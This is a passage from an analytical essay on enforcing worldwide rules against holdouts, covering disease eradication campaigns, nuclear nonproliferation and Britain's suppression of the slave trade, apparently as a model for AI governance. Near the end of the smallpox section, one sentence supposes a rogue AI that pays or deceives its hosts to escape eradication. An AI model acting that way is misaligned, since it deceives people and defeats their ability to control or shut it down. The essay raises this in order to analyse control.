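A change of method also made the job easier for weak states. Teams searched for outbreaks, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them, instead of trying to vaccinate almost everybody. Stanley Music, an American doctor who ran the campaign in a quarter of Bangladesh, recalls in *The Reminiscences of Stanley I. Music, DTPH, MD*, a 2008 interview, that the country had about 10,000 births a day. Even perfect vaccination coverage would have started to fall the next day. A country that could find its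 outbreaks didn't need to keep vaccination coverage across its whole population above p*.

WHO could not force a government to do any of this. Its staff argued, pleaded and sometimes went over the heads of health officials to presidents and prime ministers. Their hardest case was India, which reported 64 percent of the world's cases in 1967. *Struggling to a monumental triumph* (Bhattacharya, 2007), a history based on unpublished letters, reports that many senior Indian officials thought eradication was impossible and planned to cut the program's budget. Henderson approached the head of India's health services in February 1967, and promises of more aid persuaded the government to stay in the program. The aid was in effect a side payment, though much of it came as staff and equipment.

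WHO later made an exception to its own rules to avoid delaying India's campaign. It normally expected countries to buy any equipment they made themselves, but *India and the Himalayan Area*, another chapter of the official history, records that WHO bought Indian-made jeeps because waiting for the government to buy them would have taken too long. At one point, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, an article on the campaign's African origins, more than 150,000 field workers were searching for the disease in India. The country still reported 188,003 cases in 1974, or 86 percent of the world total, but reported none in 1976.

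One country's failure to stop smallpox could undo another's success. Bangladesh had stopped transmission in 1970, while it was still East Pakistan, but returning refugees brought the disease back after the war of independence. An epidemic in Botswana began with cases from South Africa. The last outbreak, in Somalia, started after refugees fled fighting in Ethiopia. Some governments also hid cases. Before WHO declared smallpox eradicated, it sent 22 independent commissions to 63 countries to check, at least two years after each area's last known case.

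### Force in South Asia

In the last stages of the smallpox campaign in India and Bangladesh, between 1973 and 1975, some of WHO's foreign doctors intimidated local health officials and helped vaccinate people against their will. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* describes a case, uncovered by the historian Paul Greenough, in which health officials in the Indian state of Bihar went with police to a tribal person's house in 1975. It adds that coerced vaccination was not common. Bhattacharya (2008), in *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*, also calls force the exception.

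Foreign doctors could not have vaccinated people by force on their own. They needed the national government's clearance to enter and work in the country, and they ran a real risk of a violent reaction. Unpublished correspondence suggests that WHO staff carefully planned forcible vaccination with South Asian politicians, soldiers and police. Almost everyone involved later played down these links.

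Bhattacharya's earlier history describes the clearest example of who held the power, an outbreak at Pawa Puri, a village in Bihar. In January 1975, a search team found a large cluster of cases there. Several hundred Jain pilgrims, whose community was averse to vaccination, were visiting the village every day. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi did not want her government to be blamed for a global failure, so her office pressed reluctant state officials. The central government also cleared the Bihar Military Police to help, and they cordoned off affected villages and protected the vaccination teams. Larry Brilliant, an American working for WHO, coordinated the response, but only after Bihar's chief secretary had negotiated permission. India's last homegrown case came four months later.

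WHO depended on Gandhi as an enforcer but did not control her, and her support was unreliable. At another point, her health minister froze the number of foreign staff WHO could deploy, and state officials came under less pressure to cooperate.

In Bangladesh, foreign staff had more freedom. Music recalls that the government mostly did not interfere while his team built a parallel organization. The team roughly doubled the pay of the health ministry staff who worked for it, gave them motorbikes and posted guards around infected villages. When WHO's office refused to raise the guards' wages during a famine, Music invented villages, outbreaks and workers on paper and divided the extra money among the real workers. When fuel ran out, the team secretly drained it from an army train. Music later described the role as that of an "imperialistic dictator." This is one man's account, given more than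 30 years later, but it shows how much an outsider could do in place of a weak government once it had agreed to let him in.

Coercion contained outbreaks in the short run, but it also caused resentment among local health workers and the public, and may have made people more hostile to later vaccination campaigns. It is hard to say how much distrust it caused, because India was also running a coercive family-planning campaign at the time. Later vaccinators would face the distrust from both campaigns. California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* describes how the family-planning campaign made people suspicious of smallpox workers, and quotes Bhattacharya as saying, "People's bodies still remember what was done to them."

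### Polio's last two countries

Polio shows how long a few holdouts can delay a campaign that has succeeded almost everywhere else. In 2009, India reported 741 of the world's 1,604 cases, and many people expected it to be the last country to eliminate the disease, if it ever did. Its last case came in January 2011. *Involvement of Civil Society in India's Polio Eradication Program* attributes part of the success to a change made after the government found in the 1990s that vaccination booths, though crowded, were missing large numbers of children. It sent vaccinators out to find them. India was a weak link, but it was willing to improve and its government was able to organize the work.

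Wild poliovirus is now endemic only in Pakistan and Afghanistan. *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (Herriman, 2026) counts 52 cases worldwide in 2025, 31 in Pakistan and 21 in Afghanistan. Pakistan alone had an estimated 20,000 cases a year in the early 1990s, according to *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (Xinhua, 2026).

In 2026, polio cases fell in Pakistan and rose in Afghanistan. Pakistan had reported ten cases by late November, eight of them in the northwestern province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026). Afghanistan already had 42 by October 23, twice its total for all of 2025. The two countries' combined 52 cases already equal their total for the previous year. Afghan authorities blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). If they are right,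 infections carried from Pakistan into Afghanistan have partly offset Pakistan's own progress.

Pakistan has enough vaccinators, and its December 2026 campaign plans to reach more than 45 million children under five. But polio transmission persists in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa after several such campaigns, and officials there are asking religious leaders and the media to counter misinformation (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026*, 2026). More vaccine will not help much if parents refuse it.

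The vaccine has been another obstacle. *Should there be a World Health Assembly resolution for malaria eradication?*, which argues against one, criticizes the polio campaign for relying only on a live oral vaccine. In rare cases the weakened virus in that vaccine can cause polio, and it had come to cause many times more cases than the wild virus. The counts above cover only the wild virus.

Governments cannot save much by controlling polio instead of eradicating it, unless they accept many more cases. One study in the review by Sicuri and colleagues estimated that holding polio at about 1,500 cases a year for 20 years would cost around $10 billion. Routine vaccination alone would cost about $3.5 billion over the same period, but might leave 200,000 people paralyzed every year. The whole world therefore has to keep spending heavily because of transmission in two countries.

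### Guinea worm and the cost of the last cases

Guinea worm is a parasite that people catch by drinking from stagnant water. About a year later, a worm up to a meter long emerges through the skin, and if the patient cools the wound in a pond, the worm releases larvae that can infect others. The disease has no vaccine or cure. The campaign against it, led by WHO, the Carter Center and other organizations, teaches villagers to filter their water, treats ponds with larvicide and keeps patients away from them.

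Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues (2017), several of whom worked for WHO or the Carter Center, studied what this cost in *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*. Cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million in 21 countries in 1986 to 25 in four countries in 2016. They estimate the cost over the whole period to 2020 at $432 million, or about $11 for each case prevented. But in countries that still had the disease between 2009 and 2014, the median annual cost per remaining case was $31,224, with a range of $533 to $166,951.

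Most of the $31,000 per case goes on searching places where the worm may no longer exist, not on treating patients, so the cost per case rises as cases disappear. Some of the increase also came from the work itself becoming more expensive. Fighting in South Sudan kept health workers out of some areas and made the program there especially expensive. In Chad, dogs turned out to carry the worm, and costs rose steadily. The campaign missed its first two target dates, 1995 and 2009, because it was short of money, and its third, 2015, mainly because of insecurity and the infected dogs.

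Other campaigns have the same problem. *Benchmarking the Cost per Person of Mass Treatment for Selected Neglected Tropical Diseases* explains that the last infections tend to be in hard-to-reach places or among people who refuse treatment. A long final phase can also tire donors, who may then switch to a cheaper strategy too early. In the gap-filling model's terms, the last gaps may be small but often cost the most per unit to close.

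Whether eliminating the last cases is worth the money depends on what else the money could buy. Fitzpatrick and colleagues compared eradicating guinea worm with holding it at its 2015 level. Neither option was clearly better in cost per year of healthy life saved up to 2030. Eradication looks better over a longer period, because control never ends, and eradication also frees people from the risk of catching the disease. A government with many sicker patients could reasonably put them first. One critic has argued that the affected countries should take the lead in deciding, since eradication draws resources from their other health programs. In *Reply to: Rethinking disease eradication*, Hopkins, Ijaz and colleagues (2021), most of whom work at the Carter Center, answer that such campaigns also strengthen health systems.

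### Whether anyone acted as an enforcer

Capacity building accounted for most of the progress in all three campaigns. Aid also kept India's government in the smallpox campaign when it was close to cutting back, and police helped contain a few of the most difficult outbreaks. Force probably hastened the end of smallpox more than it made eradication possible, since many other countries eliminated the disease with little or no sign of force, but there is no way to know what would have happened in 1975 without the police. Guinea worm came close to zero through training, filters and patient searching. The same kind of help cut polio by more than 99 percent in Pakistan, but it has not overcome refusal there or stopped the virus from moving with refugees.

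None of these campaigns had a global enforcer. WHO could recruit donors, send experts and embarrass a prime minister, but it could not vaccinate anyone in a country whose government refused. The Indian government came closest to being an enforcer, but only within India. Music's team took over much of the work in its part of Bangladesh, but with the government's permission. Eradication remained a weakest-link problem, and smallpox disappeared because every country eventually succeeded, with a great deal of help.

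Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. It had no animal hosts, infected people without symptoms did not pass it on, and the rash was easy to recognize. One successful vaccination gave long-lasting protection, and the vaccine survived hot weather. A virus also cannot plan, so smallpox could not find out where the search teams were going next, move its last copies to a country hostile to WHO, or offer a government money for shelter. No health minister had anything to gain from keeping it in circulation. A rogue AI, by contrast, might be able to pay or deceive its hosts, and some of them might want it to stay.

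## What have payments, sanctions and force achieved against the spread of nuclear weapons?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people once expected. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Payments and promises of protection have persuaded several governments to give up weapons or do without them, and the threat of sanctions has probably kept others from starting a program. Force has delayed some programs but has never deprived anyone of a finished bomb. The strikes on Iran have left inspectors unable to account for enough uranium to make about ten bombs.

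### Restraint or weakest link?

Barrett treats nonproliferation as a problem of mutual restraint and securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link problem. According to his table in AI Impacts, mutual restraint requires treaties and norms but not financing.

A single new nuclear state can undo the restraint of others, but it doesn't always. A commentary in 19FortyFive, a defense news site, quotes former US Secretary of State George Shultz's warning that "proliferation begets proliferation." Pakistan sped up its program after India's test in 1974, but Japan and South Korea still have no bomb 20 years after North Korea's first test. A new nuclear state does a lot of damage without making everyone else's restraint worthless, so the weaker-link rule describes the problem better than a strict minimum.

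The choice of label affects what an enforcer has to do. Weapons programs mostly fit mutual restraint, so the enforcer can concentrate on the few governments that both want a bomb and could build one, and a failure is damaging but not final. Loose bomb material mostly fits the weakest-link rule, so the enforcer has to reach every site that holds it, including sites in friendly countries, because one theft might be enough. Barrett's table is misleading about money, though, because restraint has often been expensive. Governments that could have had the bomb wanted something in return for going without.

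### Buying restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body. In return, members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five powers promise to negotiate toward disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

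The treaty offers almost the same terms to every country, so they are generous to one that never wanted a bomb but inadequate for one with a dangerous neighbor. The United States has offered some countries more through separate deals, the most important of which are its promises to defend allies such as Germany, Japan and South Korea. These promises work as side payments, since the ally gives up the idea of its own bomb in return for the protection of American nuclear weapons. The United States has to do little to keep the promises as long as nobody challenges them, but they could draw it into a nuclear war.

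When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the main worry was that a government could not afford to guard its nuclear weapons and material. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million in the first year on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Over two decades, the Pentagon's part of the program cost less than $10 billion. It helped deactivate about 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy about 900 long-range missiles. Related American programs paid for fences, alarms and better locks at storage sites. In 1994, an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly guarded plant in Kazakhstan.

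Some of those missiles would have been scrapped anyway, because arms control treaties required it. Even so, this is probably the best example of capacity building against a weakest-link problem since the eradication of smallpox. But it depended on consent, and when Russia ended most of the joint work on its own nuclear sites after the 2014 dispute over Crimea, the United States could not continue alone.

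### What happened to Ukraine and North Korea

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia in exchange for fuel for its power reactors, American money for dismantling missiles, and the Budapest Memorandum, in which the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996. Bell et al. (2023) credit American policy with much of the success of nonproliferation, including the disarmament of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

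Russia, one of the memorandum's three guarantors, seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. It isn't clear that keeping the warheads would have protected Ukraine, which would have had to replace the launch controls and maintain the weapons while most of the world shunned it. But the next government that considers such a deal will know what happened to Ukraine. It will probably discount promises and ask for something that nobody can take back, which makes the deal more expensive.

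The deal with North Korea failed sooner. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze the reactor and related plants that could produce plutonium for bombs. In return, the United States promised fuel oil, and a group led by the United States, South Korea and Japan was to build two reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted about eight years, but construction fell far behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another way to make bomb material. Oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

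In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, cites the framework as evidence that engagement contains such programs better than isolation does. That is fair for the plutonium plants, which stayed frozen while the deal lasted, but North Korea had a second route to the bomb that inspectors were not watching. The alternative the Clinton administration considered in 1994, bombing the reactor, was also dangerous because millions of people in Seoul lived within range of North Korean artillery.

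### Sanctions that work by not being used

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions has deterred governments from starting nuclear weapons programs. Counting only the governments that the United States has punished misses this effect and makes sanctions look like a failure. New American laws in the late 1970s made the threat credible, which gave governments with a lot to lose a reason never to start a program. Those that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, which were also the least likely to give in.

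Suppose ten governments want a bomb. Eight depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea for fear of sanctions. The other two start programs, receive sanctions and carry on. Someone who counts only the sanctions imposed would conclude that they failed both times, although the threat of sanctions deterred eight of the ten governments.

Miller tested the argument on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programs. Miller found that since the late 1970s, sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear programs but have not halted programs already under way. The overall trend is consistent with this. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile from about the time of the study, nearly a dozen states started programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple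 had done so since. South Korea and Taiwan had already started programs when they held back under American pressure.

This is the best statistical evidence available, but it cannot fully separate the effect of threats from the effect of protection. The countries most dependent on the United States also tend to be the ones it defends, so they need a bomb less. For South Korea, losing American protection would have been a worse punishment than losing trade. Few governments have seriously tried to build a bomb, so a handful of cases can change the statistics a lot.

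A threat of punishment also has to come with a believable promise that the punishment will stop if the target complies. An enforcer that can punish whenever it likes has trouble making that promise believable. CNAS (2019), a Washington research group, warned that the United States had repeatedly punished adversaries even after they took steps to limit their programs, and named Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya. Libya gave up its program in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Iran accepted strict limits in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. President Donald Trump withdrew from that deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. In a roundtable on Miller's later book, published by the scholars' forum ISSF, one contributor remarks that presidents are tempted to abandon commitments made by the other political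 party.

### Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria

Countries have targeted nuclear sites or materials in non-nuclear states more than a dozen times since 1941, mostly during wars that were already under way (Fuhrmann, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*). Fuhrmann and Kreps found only two peacetime strikes up to 2012, both by Israel (*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*).

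In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. The losses were small for a military operation. Israel lost no planes, and the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously.

It is harder to say how much time the attack on Osirak gained. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that France, which had been a critical supplier, refused to help Iraq's program afterward. But the Belfer Center brief argues that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to gain experience, not to make plutonium for bombs, and that the attack triggered a far more focused and determined effort to get them. By the time the Gulf War interrupted that effort in 1991, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

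Both accounts can be true. The raid made the plutonium route harder, and Iraq put its effort into a secret uranium enrichment program, which outsiders were less likely to notice. The United States and its allies bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991 with limited success, because they didn't know where all the sites were. UN inspectors found and dismantled most of what was left, which they could do only because Iraq had lost the war. Nobody can know how quickly Saddam Hussein would have moved if Israel had not bombed the reactor. He was already at war with Iran and had other reasons to want a bomb.

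Syria is the clearest success. In September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar that was almost ready to operate. 19FortyFive notes that nobody found any enrichment or reprocessing plants, so Syria seems to have had little else to build on. Syria did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it tried to rebuild. The delay has lasted 19 years so far, though this is partly due to the civil war that began in 2011. Israel said nothing about the raid for more than a decade, which made it easier for Syria's government to say little and not retaliate.

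Unlike the countries targeted later, each of these had concentrated its facilities in one place, so a single raid could destroy most of what mattered.

### The 2003 war in Iraq

Unlike an air strike, an invasion can replace a government that wants the bomb. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq and overthrew its government, largely on the grounds that it was hiding nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs. An American-led search team reported the next year that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, so the invasion did not delay an Iraqi bomb. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and it cost the United States about $800 billion in direct spending.

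In the gap-filling model, the enforcer's typical mistake is to overlook a holdout. In Iraq, it instead fought an enormously expensive war to close a gap that didn't exist. UN inspectors in the country had found no sign of a revived nuclear program, but they had no power to stop the invasion.

The Iraq war's effect on other governments is disputed. Libya gave up its program nine months after the invasion, and some people credit its fear of being invaded next, but it had also been negotiating for years to get sanctions lifted. North Korea continued its program and tested a bomb three years after the invasion.

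### The strikes on Iran

On June 13, 2025, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States later joined. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three uranium enrichment plants known to be operating. A larger war began on February 28, 2026, with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Most of the heavy American bombing stopped in June, when the two sides signed a memorandum. Within weeks they were exchanging strikes again, and Trump declared the ceasefire over but agreed to more talks (RFE/RL, *Trump Says US Agrees To Further Talks With Iran*).

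Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program vary. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, put it at three to five years. Officials and experts quoted by Jakes (2026), in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands*, thought the war might have slowed the program but had not stopped it. The estimate depends partly on whether it refers to the time needed to rebuild the whole program or to make a first bomb from what remains.

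A considerable part of Iran's nuclear program may remain. When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, meaning that 60 percent of it was uranium-235, the kind used in bombs. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. The stockpile contained 0.6 × 440.9, or about 265 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Bomb makers prefer uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work needed to reach that level is already done. An Iranian lawmaker claims that neither the uranium nor the centrifuges used to enrich it were damaged (International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026)), but nobody outside Iran can check this.

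The IAEA's guidelines call for inspectors to verify such material every month, but they have not been able to do so since the bombing began. The agency can no longer establish the size or location of Iran's uranium stockpile, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). It also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared this plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. By November 2026, the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, including some that inspectors used to collect routinely.

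So far the strikes have not made Iran's government more compliant. American intelligence analysts concluded in July that they were unlikely to soften its negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026)). The June memorandum called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in exchange for a waiver of sanctions (AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026)). In November, Iran ruled out sending the uranium abroad. It also told the IAEA that it would not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks, though it promised to resume inspections when conditions allowed (AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). If Iran decided to build a bomb, which none of this proves it has, outsiders would now be less likely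 to find out in time.

The 2026 war with Iran had cost the Pentagon $47.1 billion by late October, including nearly $30 billion for munitions, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran war has cost Pentagon more than $47B* (2026). That figure excludes repairs to American bases and the war's costs to Israel, Iran and their neighbors. Only part of the spending was for nonproliferation, because Trump had other aims, including destroying Iran's missiles (Sullivan, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, 2026). Still, the total is more than four times what the Pentagon spent on the Nunn-Lugar program in two decades, before adjusting for inflation.

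### When do attacks work?

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that bombing Iran would work because Iran had spread its facilities over many sites (some possibly secret), depended less on foreign suppliers than Iraq and Syria had, and had enough skilled people to rebuild. Those doubts have held up fairly well. Fuhrmann and Kreps also thought an attack was less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. That changed in 2024, when the two countries exchanged missile and air strikes.

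The Belfer Center brief proposes a more general pattern, in which the effect of an attack depends on how far the country's program has advanced. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, as Syria perhaps did. A country partway to making its own bomb material may give up or continue, because an attack raises the cost of a bomb but gives the government a new reason to want one. A country that has already mastered the process can rebuild quickly and may speed up. The brief named Iran as an example of this 14 years before the strikes. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on very few cases, and each requires a guess about what would have happened without an attack.

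A military strike can delay a nuclear program but make the government more determined to build a bomb. Suppose a government could build a bomb in four years and has a 30 percent chance of choosing to. A strike delays the earliest date to eight years but raises the chance to 60 percent. The strike helps between the fourth year and the eighth, when there would otherwise have been a 30 percent chance of a bomb. After that, a bomb is twice as likely as it would have been. The strike is worthwhile only if something useful happens in the extra time, such as a deal or a change of government, or if the attacker is prepared to strike again. A second strike will probably be harder, because the target will have moved its plants underground or hidden them better.

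### Does a dominant enforcer explain why so few states have the bomb?

The case that the United States slowed the spread of nuclear weapons is strong for the years after the late 1970s. Its threats became more credible, new weapons programs became rare, and the countries that depended on it most were the least likely to start one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty alone was not enough, since Iraq, Libya and Taiwan all worked on weapons after joining it. All three stopped under outside pressure, much of it American.

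Most countries have never tried to build a bomb. A country without a serious enemy has reason to go without nuclear weapons even if no enforcer stops it, because they are expensive and likely to alarm its neighbors. Some countries that did try seem to have stopped mainly for reasons of their own. Argentina and Brazil wound down competing programs after civilians replaced their military governments, and they agreed to inspect each other. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them as the Cold War and apartheid were ending. The United States had put pressure on all three for years, but the timing of their decisions fits domestic and regional events better than it fits that pressure.

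The United States and the Soviet Union, rivals that agreed on little else, each enforced nonproliferation on their own side. Bell et al. acknowledge that the two countries built the system together and that the Soviet Union had its own reasons to keep the bomb away from its allies.

The United States also didn't enforce its rules equally. In the 1980s, it waived sanctions on Pakistan because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Bell et al. also count the deals that kept the Israeli, South African and Pakistani arsenals out of public view as achievements, which is a much lower standard than preventing those arsenals. Governments have used force selectively too. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks and serious plans for attacks between 1941 and 2000. They found that governments attack when they fear that the other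 country would use the bomb or become more aggressive, and that they will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough. An enforcer that acts out of fear for its own safety will therefore do a lot about its own enemies but may do little about countries that threaten only others.

American power probably explains why several countries that wanted the bomb went without it, but not why most countries never wanted it. It did not turn nonproliferation into a best-shot problem, since Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea all got the bomb despite American objections. Once a country has the bomb, attacking it becomes far more dangerous. The world has been able to live with these four failures because each new arsenal adds to the danger without making all other countries' restraint useless.

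### Why enforcement was possible at all

The physical difficulty of making bomb material helped enforcers. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a country that wants a bomb has to either enrich uranium, usually with thousands of centrifuges, or make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel. Either route normally takes years and large, specialized plants. For a long time, most countries also had to buy essential parts from a few exporters. After India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, the main exporters agreed on common limits to their sales, which gave them a way to obstruct weapons programs.

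Civilian nuclear energy programs spread knowledge useful for building weapons, but Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with such programs are no more likely than others to seek or acquire the bomb. The programs also discourage proliferation, because they attract monitoring that can reveal weapons work and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

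Enforcers also had plenty of time to act. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003. In the 22 years between then and the first large strikes, other countries tried talks, sanctions, sabotage and a deal. Even with that much time, enforcers missed some nuclear work. Iraq's secret program went largely undetected before 1991, and Iran did not disclose its enrichment plant near Qom until 2009.

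Most of these advantages apply to making the material. Once it exists, a few trucks can carry it, and a small, hidden plant may be enough to turn it into a bomb. So Israel and the United States could wreck Iran's known enrichment plants and still not know whether they had prevented a bomb. For AI, the large data centers that train a model resemble the enrichment plants, and the finished weights resemble the uranium. But anyone who has the weights can copy them, which is impossible with uranium.

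## How well has a single power enforced a rule on everyone else?

Single powers have enforced rules on the rest of the world fairly well when they controlled something that rule-breakers needed, and badly when they had to catch violators one at a time. Britain's navy spent decades chasing slave ships without reducing the trade much, then nearly ended it in Brazil within two years by sending warships into the country's harbors. Most countries have passed laws against money laundering under threat of losing access to dollar payments, though plenty of laundering continues. Governments and companies have disabled large networks of infected computers but often left the computers infected.

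### Does the world need one stabilizer?

Hegemonic stability theory holds that the world economy is most likely to be open and stable when one state is much stronger than the rest. The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the best-known version in a 1973 book on the Great Depression. He argued that the slump was so bad because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States would not. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) quotes his conclusion that "there has to be a stabilizer—one stabilizer."

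The reasoning is the same as for Mancur Olson's privileged group, in that one member, the dominant state, gains enough from stability to provide it alone. *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) lists what such a state has to do, including keeping its market open during recessions, supplying a currency that others can use and lending in a crisis.

Kindleberger's stabilizer mostly provides benefits to other states. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes this "benevolent" strand of the theory from a "coercive" one, in which the dominant state makes others comply. An enforcer facing determined holdouts must coerce them at least sometimes.

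The theory has not predicted well. In the 1970s its main proponents, Krasner among them, expected American decline to make the world economy less open and less stable. American output had fallen from about 58 percent of the rich market economies' total in 1953 to about 40 percent in 1970, yet international trade kept growing faster than the world economy. This doesn't clearly refute the theory, because the American share stopped falling at about that time and was still about 40 percent in 1986, so the world may never have lost its stabilizer. The theory also rests largely on two examples, Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, by the economist Barry Eichengreen, finds that the theory helps explain some of that history but is hard to reconcile with much of the rest.

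Stone and colleagues call the theory "rather thoroughly discredited," though they still think the distribution of power matters. In their model, the leading state decides how much effort to demand, and the others decide whether to join. A very large leader ends up with a small group that contributes a lot, while a smaller leader gets more members but less from each. Under the minimum rule, a small, committed group achieves nothing unless the leader can also deal with the countries outside it. Trade is weak evidence of whether a leader can do that, since open trade survives a good deal of cheating. Attempts to enforce one specific ban are better evidence.

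### Chasing slave ships at sea

British ships carried about half of the captives who crossed the Atlantic in the years before Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807. Britain then tried to stop other countries' trade as well. It had by far the strongest navy in the world, but in peacetime its warships could not legally search a foreign merchant ship without permission from the ship's government. Every government that withheld permission was therefore a weak link, because slave traders could avoid British searches by sailing under its flag.

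Britain tried to buy permission to search other countries' ships for slaves. In January 1815 it promised Portugal £300,000 for slave ships it had already seized, under The Gazette's *Convention between Great Britain and Portugal*. A day later, in a *Treaty concerning the slave trade*, it also wrote off what Portugal still owed on a £600,000 loan. Portugal gave up slave trading north of the equator, but its trade south of the equator remained legal and was more than enough to supply Brazil. In 1817 Spain accepted £400,000 and promised to ban the trade from May 1820. The Anglo-Spanish *Treaty concerning the slave trade* let each navy search the other country's merchant ships but seize only those with captives on board, so a ship carrying shackles could wait off Africa until the patrol left and then load captives.

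These side payments persuaded countries to sign but did not produce much compliance. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), report that slave traders shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. When sailing under one country's flag became unsafe, they switched to another, often the American flag.

Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues (2014), in *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century*, measured how much of the slave trade continued despite efforts to suppress it. Slave ships made or attempted about 9,000 voyages after 1807, and the navies of all countries together stopped fewer than a quarter of them. Only one in three of the ships they stopped had captives on board. Traders landed 2.8 million people in the Americas, while the navies and other authorities freed about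 181,000, or about 6 percent of those taken from Africa. Many of those freed had to serve years of "apprenticeship," some in conditions close to slavery.

Britain added ships to its patrols against the slave trade, but the trade continued. It kept fewer than ten ships off West Africa before 1835 and about 30 from 1844 to the early 1850s. At the peak, more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy was on these patrols, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarizes research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. Yet in the late 1840s, traders were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the height of the trade in the 1780s. Britain was partly responsible, because in 1846 it stopped favoring sugar from its own colonies, which raised demand for sugar that enslaved people grew in Brazil and Cuba.

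### Force in Brazil's harbors

Brazil was the largest market for enslaved people, and Britain had been pressing it for decades to stop importing them. When Brazil needed recognition as an independent country in the 1820s, Britain demanded an end to the slave trade in return. Brazil signed a treaty to end the trade in 1826 and passed a law against it in 1831. *Britain and Brazil (1808–1914)*, an essay by the historian Leslie Bethell, describes the law as *para inglês ver*, "for the English to see." Traders illegally brought in more than 750,000 people between 1831 and 1850.

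In 1845 the British Parliament authorized the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships and try their cases in British courts, which may itself have been illegal. Imports of enslaved people still reached 60,000 in 1848. In 1850 Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, ordered warships into Brazilian waters and ports, where they seized and burned slave ships and exchanged fire with coastal forts. That September Brazil passed a new law against the trade, and this time the government enforced it. Traders landed 3,278 enslaved people in 1851 and fewer than 1,000 in 1852. The last known attempt to land more was in 1855.

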